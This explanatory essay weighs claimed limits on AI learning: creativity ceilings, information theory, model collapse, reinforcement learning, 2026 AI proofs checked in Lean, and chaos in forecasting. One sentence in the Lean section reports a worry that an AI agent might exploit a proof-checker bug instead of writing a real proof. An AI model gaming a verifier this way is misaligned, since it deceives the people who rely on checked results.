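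At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the text would use about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 270 times McCandlish's figure but well short of the run Sevilla's team thought feasible. Many developers would run out of text sooner, because they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run.

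Developers can also use the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through a data set were almost as good as new text, but the benefit faded after that. Four passes through 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁹ operations. For larger runs, developers would need other material, such as private documents, recordings, or text and solutions that models produce.

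## Can a model go beyond the data it was trained on?

Model-written text could replace scarce human text only if it can teach a model something that the original data didn't. Several researchers have argued that it can't, because a model is limited to what its data contain. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, made a similar argument about creativity in "The Cat Sat on the …?" (2025), where he calculated that a language model's creativity can never exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

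### A cap on creativity

Cropley starts from a standard definition, in which a creative product is both effective (useful or fit for its purpose) and original. He gives effectiveness and novelty a score from 0 to 1 each and multiplies them, so a product that lacks either one scores 0. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes how he applied this to next-token prediction. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it fits, but everyone expects it. "Red wrench" is unexpected but makes little sense. Cropley assumes that novelty falls by exactly as much as effectiveness rises. If effectiveness is p, novelty is 1 − p, and

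creativity = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

The squared term is never negative, so the score peaks at 1/4, when p is 1/2. A word with p at 0.9 or 0.1 scores only 0.09.

Cropley then places 0.25 on an existing scale of human creativity, at the boundary between amateur and professional work. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that models "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles".

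The algebra is correct, but the assumption behind it is weak. The paper infers from a negative correlation that novelty is "one minus the Effectiveness". Ukv, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objects that this doesn't follow. If novelty were 1 − p², for example, it would still fall as effectiveness rose, but the peak would be 0.38. If it were √(1 − p²), the peak would be 0.5. The comparison with professionals depends on the exact peak, so using another curve could change the result.

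Probability is also a poor measure of effectiveness. The most likely continuation of a sentence may be a common misconception, and the best next step in a proof may be one that few people would expect. The formula is not specific to neural networks either. A novelist's next word has some probability given the words before it, so the same reasoning would cap novelists at 0.25.

Even if the cap held for single words, it wouldn't carry over to whole works. Suppose a model writes 1,000 words and gives each one a probability of 0.9. Each word scores p(1 − p) = 0.09, but the probability of the whole text is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, so almost certainly nobody has written it before. Its effectiveness needn't be close to zero, because readers judge a story by whether it works, not by how probable its wording is. If we applied p(1 − p) to the whole text, a masterpiece and a dull report of the same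 length would both score practically zero. The calculation doesn't show that the text is original, since an improbable sequence of words can still express a familiar idea.

Tests of actual models have given mixed results. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* reports that models such as GPT-4 beat the average person at naming ten words as different from one another as possible, but fell well short of highly creative people. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different models tend to give similar answers. These weaknesses in particular models are real, but they aren't evidence for a mathematical limit.

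Cropley's calculation also leaves out selection. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, James Lei, chief executive of the legal platform Sparrow, describes creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". A system could produce a thousand unlikely ideas and keep the one that works, and that idea would be both novel and effective.

### The data processing inequality

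A more general argument comes from information theory. The mutual information of two quantities, I(X; Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about X disappear when you learn Y. The data processing inequality applies when someone computes Z from Y, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with X. It states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Suppose a blurred photograph of a car could show any of four equally likely number plates, so two bits of information are needed to identify the right one. Software can turn the photograph into a sharp image of one plate, but the choice of plate is still a guess. A list of cars seen nearby might identify the right plate, but that list would be additional data.

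A trained model can't contain more information about a fact about the world than its training text and whatever else its designers supplied. Text that the model writes can't contain more than the model does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output for many rounds. No round can increase the model's information about the fact, however the model generates the data and learns from them. They assume that no signal about the fact enters from outside, and note that new data or a check against true answers would break this assumption.

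### What computation can add

The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, but finding them takes an enormous amount of computation, which the data processing inequality ignores. The table of best moves isn't random, so there is no uncertainty about it to remove. Its mutual information with anything is therefore zero, including with a perfect player or a program that moves at random. The inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, so we can't use it to determine whether training can improve a chess program.

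DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example of such an improvement. It started with the rules and no human games. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search looked ahead from those suggestions, and the rules determined the result of each game. Training then adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the actual results, which improved the next search. After many rounds, AlphaZero played at a superhuman level.

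Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. The network stores megabytes of learnt strategy, but a short program containing the rules and the training method can reproduce it, so it contains hardly any information by standard measures, including Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. A player with limited time would get much more from the trained network than from the rules of chess alone.

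Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simpler example. A list of 1,024 digits is all 0s except for a single 1. The full list gives the position of the 1, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has time to read only half the list learns 5.5 bits on average, and would learn more by reading further, even though the list stays the same. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the data processing inequality limits every method but can't show which method will do best within that limit.

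Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Consider every program P that runs within a time limit T and assigns probabilities to the possible data X. Find the one that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The second term is the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. The winning program's length is the epiplexity. The surprise that remains under that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner. A good cipher's output has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

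They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Perfect predictions almost at once | Low | Low |
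| 30 | None | Low | High |
| 54 | Slow, continuing improvement | High | Medium |

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Computation can therefore produce useful training data, noise or trivial patterns, depending on the process.

Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with high epiplexity exist, but the amount their proof guarantees grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. They call this very modest and far below what they see in natural data.

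### Models trained on their own output

If a model learnt perfectly from unlimited text generated by an earlier model, it would become an exact copy. Zenil and colleagues point out that this gives it no direction in which to improve. In practice, models learn imperfectly, and the errors can build up over generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

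When each generation of a model learns only from the previous generation's output, errors can come from three sources. A finite sample can miss rare things, a network may be unable to represent the original pattern exactly, and training may not find the best weights. As an example of sampling error, suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words and each generation learns from a sample of 10,000. The chance that a sample misses the word is about 37%. Once the word is missing, no later generation can recover it, so if the process continues forever, only one word survives.

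Sampling alone can take a long time to do this. In Zenil and colleagues' calculation for the same kind of process, the chance that two randomly chosen words differ falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation, where N is the sample size. With samples of 10,000, that chance would take about 7,000 generations to halve. Rare words vanish much sooner, and the other two kinds of error can speed up the loss.

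Shumailov and colleagues took a small language model, OPT-125m, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from the articles, trained a new model on the continuations, and repeated the process. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34, meaning it seemed to be choosing between roughly 34 equally likely tokens at each step. Over the generations, perplexity worsened, rising by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

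When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Developers don't normally throw away their old data, so this version is closer to practice. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) presents evidence that adding synthetic data to the real data, rather than replacing the real data, avoids collapse altogether. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that this can work even as synthetic text accumulates and the share of real data falls towards zero.

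Zenil and colleagues describe a model that gives real data some weight in each round. If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap between the model and the real data falls to 1% of its original size after 99 rounds and keeps shrinking. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original gap always remains. The weights approach zero in both cases, but only in the first do they add up to enough correction to close the gap.

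Other results are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified type of model, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks toward zero. The papers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of purely real data, so a model can count as collapsed if it improves less than it might have. The more optimistic papers define collapse as errors that keep growing from one generation to the next. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that some models can collapse severely even when the real data are kept, though sufficiently well-behaved ones can avoid it.

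*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) shows that filtering synthetic examples with a verifier can also prevent collapse. Without an outside verifier, a model can still improve for a while. Wang and colleagues had a model invent maths problems and treat its most frequent answer to each as correct. Its accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds and was falling by the ninth.

The early gain doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because a model's most frequent answer is often better than a single attempt, as with the voting in the million-step Tower of Hanoi. Training can make that answer more common, even when it is wrong. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which improved small models using only data they had generated, acknowledges the same problem and says the method "can only amplify existing knowledge".

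### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning with a verifier rewards a model for right answers rather than for imitation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also includes problems that the model seldom solves. For example, if a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%.

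Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts (k) increased, the original models caught up and generally overtook them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on one set of mathematics problems it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
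|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a group of coding problems, however, the trained model solved one that its starting model hadn't.

Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a school-level set, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The same was true of five of the six clear cases on AIME.

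A likely explanation is that a model trained this way learns only from answers it already produces. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem during training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, eight attempts will include a success less than 0.1% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reward. AlphaZero had an easier start because even random chess games sometimes end in checkmate. Training on solutions from a stronger model did raise pass@k at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. This fits the data processing inequality, since the stronger model supplies outside information.

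Later work has both supported and challenged their conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the initial gain came from presenting answers in the required format. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored format.

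Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also trained for more than 2,000 steps, on a wider range of tasks that included logic puzzles. They reported in 2025 that their model could solve some problems that the base model couldn't, however many attempts it had. The same year, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model separate ways of transforming a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learnt to combine more than two, which it had never practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect.

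The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the effect of training depends on the difficulty of the task. Training mostly improves reliability on problems the base model already solves, but it may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the base model's ability.

The dispute also depends on what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training expands an agent's capabilities only if the agent can solve a problem that its base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a base model that samples from its full range of tokens has some chance of writing any short answer and so can solve nearly any problem given enough attempts.

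AlphaZero would fail this test too. A random player with about 30 legal moves per turn has roughly a 10⁻⁵⁹ chance of making a particular series of 40 excellent moves. Training only made those moves more likely, but that doesn't mean the random player already knew how to play chess. Yue and colleagues' finding is informative because their base models needed only hundreds of attempts. The finding comes from particular training runs on models with at most 32 billion weights, and the researchers suggest that more training or richer interaction with an environment might go further.

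### When a search finds something new

A system that proposes answers and checks them can find a solution that is in neither its training data nor its usual output. If each proposal has probability p of being right, the system needs about 1/p proposals on average. It may be practical to generate and check a million short proposals, but not 10²⁰.

A verifier that recognises partial progress can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one. About one in 10²⁰ complete attempts succeeds. If the verifier can confirm each step separately, the system needs about 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in total. Training on the successes then makes good proposals more likely in the next search, as it did for AlphaZero.

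A long search also gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. If one proposal in a million is right and the verifier accepts one wrong proposal in every thousand, a million proposals will produce about 1,000 false solutions and one real one. A proof checker is accurate enough for such a search, but a language model grading essays probably isn't. Zenil and colleagues warn that if the same model proposes the answers and judges them, a rising score may only mean that the model agrees with itself more often. They expect open-ended science to be harder than games or proofs, because a researcher also has to work out which tests to run.

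Proof checkers and the rules of games help a system work out the consequences of what it already has. This is enough for chess and for mathematics, where AI systems have proved new theorems. But these verifiers don't supply facts about the world, so they aren't enough when a fact doesn't follow from anything in the data. Searching through all 365 dates won't reveal a stranger's birthday unless there is a record to check or someone to ask. For facts like this, the verifier has to be an observation or an experiment. Each result is new data, so the data processing inequality no longer limits the system to the information it started with.

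## What do AI's solutions to open mathematical problems show about these limits?

Mathematics offers the clearest test of claims that AI can never do a certain kind of work, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. A single checked success refutes such a claim. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What Lean checks

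Most of these results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. A Lean file contains a precise statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, has nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

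Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because the kernel never has to choose the next step. Writing a proof in enough detail for a computer to check used to be the slow part. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly spheres can pack, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

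Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

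This matters when AI produces results in bulk. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three papers, none of which had Lean code.

The kernel could also have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug.

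### Five results from 2026

| Month | Result | AI system | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The unit distance conjecture is false | An internal OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians read the proof |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false in three variables | Claude Fable | Direct calculation, Lean and Isabelle (another proof assistant) |
| September | Fluid flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations | An internal OpenAI system | Lean |
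| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Claude, guided by a mathematician | Lean and several independent checkers |
| December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | An internal OpenAI model | Lean, for the central theorem |

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid so that points once 5 apart are now 1 apart gives each point away from the edge 12 such neighbours, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. That makes about 6n pairs. Better choices of distance for larger grids give n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above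 1 by a fixed amount.

Some evidence supported the conjecture. In 2025, mathematicians proved a similar limit for typical alternative ways of measuring distance, as Morrison notes in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. But OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above 0. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the new arrangements are guaranteed to have more pairs than the grid only when n has more than a billion digits, but the conjecture concerned what happens as n grows without limit.

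OpenAI says this was a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries.

The Jacobian counterexample is the easiest of the five to check. The conjecture concerns maps that send a point to a new point using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. In one variable it is just the slope, so if it is constant and not zero, the graph is a sloping line and no two inputs give the same output. The conjecture was that the same holds with any number of variables. Baez (2026) gives the counterexample:

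F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 3xy + 4 and xy + 1 both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are just as easy to work out by hand.

Finding the map was much harder. Three polynomials of this degree have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try, and this one has coefficients as large as 12. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician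 at Anthropic, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-variable case.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description fails, in finite time. The proof lets an outside force act on the fluid, which the prize's official description allows. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

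OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify it in Lean. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it started after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using a similar approach, and Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about their progress. Such news was a useful hint, because knowing that a problem is within reach makes it easier to decide where to use computing time.

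The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis implies a limit on how far a standard estimate of the number of primes can be from the true count. For example, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁸ primes below 10³⁰, and the estimate would be wrong by less than 3 × 10¹⁵. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof followed months of work in which Alpöge guided Claude. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

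The checking took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

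The December result concerns the four-dimensional version of a sphere. The conjecture said that if a smooth space matches this sphere continuously, it also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. OpenAI's model constructed a smooth space that matches it only continuously. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a public build report in which Lean accepted the proof. OpenAI also posted six papers, totaling about 465 pages, with further claims, including that infinitely many of these "exotic" spheres exist. 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers only the central result and uses a different argument from the papers.

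Four of the five results depend on constructing something that people thought might not exist. This suits systems that can generate and test many candidates, but only the Jacobian map is easy to test directly. Each of the other three constructions also needed a long proof that it had the required property.

### The Fourier transform and two kinds of limit

Another AI result of 2026 broke a supposed limit on computation itself. The Fourier transform turns a list of n measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. If the inputs are x₀ to xₙ₋₁, output number k is

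x₀ + x₁ωᵏ + x₂ω²ᵏ + … + xₙ₋₁ω⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵏ,

where ω is a complex number that represents 1/n of a full turn. Working out each output separately takes about n² steps.

The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, reuses intermediate results. For four inputs a, b, c and d, it first calculates a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d. The four outputs are then

- (a + c) + (b + d)
- (a − c) − i(b − d)
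- (a + c) − (b + d)
- (a − c) + i(b − d).

That is two rounds of four steps, where a step multiplies two earlier numbers by constants and adds the results. Doubling n adds a round, so the total is n log₂ n steps. About a million inputs therefore take 21 million steps instead of a trillion.

For decades, nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly, and many people believed that none existed. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern gave a short proof of something close to this, on the condition that no constant in the calculation is larger than 1 in size.

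1. Describe every number in the calculation by a row of n coefficients, which record how much of each input it contains. Choose n of the available rows and take their determinant. Let M be the size of the largest determinant that any choice gives. At the start, the only rows are the inputs themselves, and M is 1.
2. A new step produces αu + βv from earlier numbers u and v. A determinant containing the new row equals α times the one with u in its place, plus β times the one with v. If α and β are at most 1 in size, M can at most double.
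3. After g steps, M is therefore at most 2ᵍ.
4. The rows for the n outputs have a determinant of size n^(n/2). So 2ᵍ must be at least n^(n/2), which means that g is at least (n/2) log₂ n.

The fast Fourier transform meets Morgenstern's condition and takes only twice this minimum. But without the condition, nobody had proved that a calculation needs anything close to n log n steps. If we merely rescale the transform by dividing every output by √n, the determinant has size 1, and the proof gives no useful minimum.

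In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The release also beat n log n for multiplying whole numbers. Many people had thought n log n was the best possible for both problems. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the minimum for the Fourier transform is about n√(log n) steps in the standard linear-circuit model, where every step combines earlier numbers as above but the constants can be any size. Andreas Maier notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that this result has a machine-checked Lean proof.

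Morgenstern's theorem is still true, so OpenAI's method must use some constants larger than 1. The result overturned only the belief that the same limit held without his restriction on the constants. People arguing for limits on AI often make the same mistake. They have a theorem for one case and know of no way around the limit in other cases, and they come to treat the limit as proven for all of them.

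The new minimum is a proved limit for every person and AI system that uses circuits of this kind. It doesn't directly cover a program that works on the binary digits of the numbers, just as the sorting theorem doesn't cover a program that counts. The result also doesn't guarantee a faster method in practice. For a million inputs, √(log₂ n) is about 4.5 and log₂ n is about 20, so the new method would be no faster if its constant factor were about 4.5 times the old method's or more.

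### Which ceiling claims fail?

Cropley's claim that language models can never reach professional or expert standards is wrong, at least in mathematics. Commenting on the unit distance proof, the number theorist Arul Shankar wrote that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas", and several other leading mathematicians praised the proof. A formula that places such a system at the boundary between amateur and professional work does not measure whether its mathematics meets expert standards.

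Accumulating errors also don't have to ruin a long piece of work. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, and the kernel would have rejected it for a single invalid step. This is evidence about a model working with a verifier that can send the model back to repair mistakes. The unit distance proof is better evidence about a model working alone, although people selected it afterwards and OpenAI tried many other problems.

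These results also refute the strong version of the claim that a model can't go beyond its training data. Nobody had proved these theorems before, so the training data contained no proofs of them to copy. But the theorems follow from known axioms, so they don't conflict with the data processing inequality, which doesn't account for the work of deriving consequences.

AI's solutions to open problems don't affect any of the impossibility theorems. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, and incompleteness never prevented a program from finding such a proof. The halting problem is still undecidable. Searching for proofs may still be intractable in the worst case, since solving a few famous problems doesn't provide a fast method for solving all problems.

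We also can't work out from these successes how often AI succeeds. Ursula Martin, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), said that OpenAI had put great resources into Erdős problems and "got lucky with this one", without telling anyone about the failures. Those failures matter to anyone predicting whether AI will solve the next problem, though a single success still disproves the claim that AI can never solve such problems. In September, OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one.

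### Ideas, understanding and the choice of problems

张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the unit distance proof a real conceptual advance that involved some new, small-scale abstractions and wasn't brute force. But he says the model combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap to a new theory.

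OpenAI's own description supports this. Number theorists knew the main tools well, but it was surprising that these tools applied to a problem about points in the plane. Mathematicians often make progress this way, so it would be odd to call it a failure only when a machine does it. Still, none of the five results shows that AI can create a new branch of mathematics. Tao argues in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) that AI does so well in mathematics partly because people spent centuries building the subject's definitions, theories and textbooks. A field without that groundwork may be harder for AI.

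In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object that AI companies treat solving them as a benchmark, when a solution is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Famous problems have been useful because a solution usually brought new methods, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that a flood of rushed solutions will break this process, and they also raise questions about credit and plagiarism.

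The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates their concern. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. The unit distance proof was easier to learn from, and outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper about it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether people now understand discrete geometry better and answered "a moderated yes".

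Some mathematicians disagree with the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, too much for any one person to fully absorb. He may be right that mathematicians will adapt, but the people who write a long proof at least understand its parts. The declaration concerns what companies choose to do with AI, not what AI can achieve, and no theorem prevents a system from also producing good explanations.

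In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to the rest of science. He points out that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of work on them. This is true of the famous conjectures, so solving them doesn't test whether a system can identify a question worth decades of attention. Frank also compares mathematics to chess, since both have formal rules that a machine can apply step by step. This comparison makes the achievement sound too mechanical, because the rules of logic allow too many steps to try them all, and good mathematicians had failed for decades to choose the right ones.

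His point about experiments is stronger, since a proof checker doesn't supply facts about the world. AI can help design a drug trial, but someone still has to run it to find out how patients respond.

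## Which scientific questions can no method answer from data and computation alone?

Some limits on science come from the world itself, so they apply to every predictor, whether a person, a physics simulation or a neural network. A proof follows from axioms, but a forecast of next month's weather also depends on measurements, which are never perfect.

### Chaos and the weather

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast begins with an error of size ε, measured as a fraction of the largest possible error, and the error doubles every d days. It fills the forecast after

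T = d × log₂(1/ε) days.

If errors double every two days, a starting error of one millionth takes about 40 days to grow to 1, because 20 doublings multiply it by about a million. Measuring 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. A year-long forecast would need a starting error of about 10⁻⁵⁵.

The limit on predicting the weather may be even stricter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so an error in a single cloud spreads quickly to the surrounding storm and more slowly to the weather of a continent. Suppose an error takes seven days to spread to the largest weather patterns from those one size smaller, and half as long for each step below that. An error that starts at a tiny scale then takes 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days to reach the largest patterns. This sum never exceeds 14, so better instruments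 could never extend the forecast beyond two weeks. Researchers call this the butterfly effect, though people often use the name for chaos in general.

The two-week limit on weather forecasts is only an estimate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. The paper also cites a more recent estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

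### Have AI weather models passed the limit?

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning. These improvements are within the two-week limit on weather prediction.

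The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has begun running an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that the model matches the skill of the centre's physics-based system from week two to week six. But most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks. Later forecasts depend on slow, large-scale patterns and give only a shift in the odds, such as a higher chance that Christmas week will be milder than usual across most of Europe.

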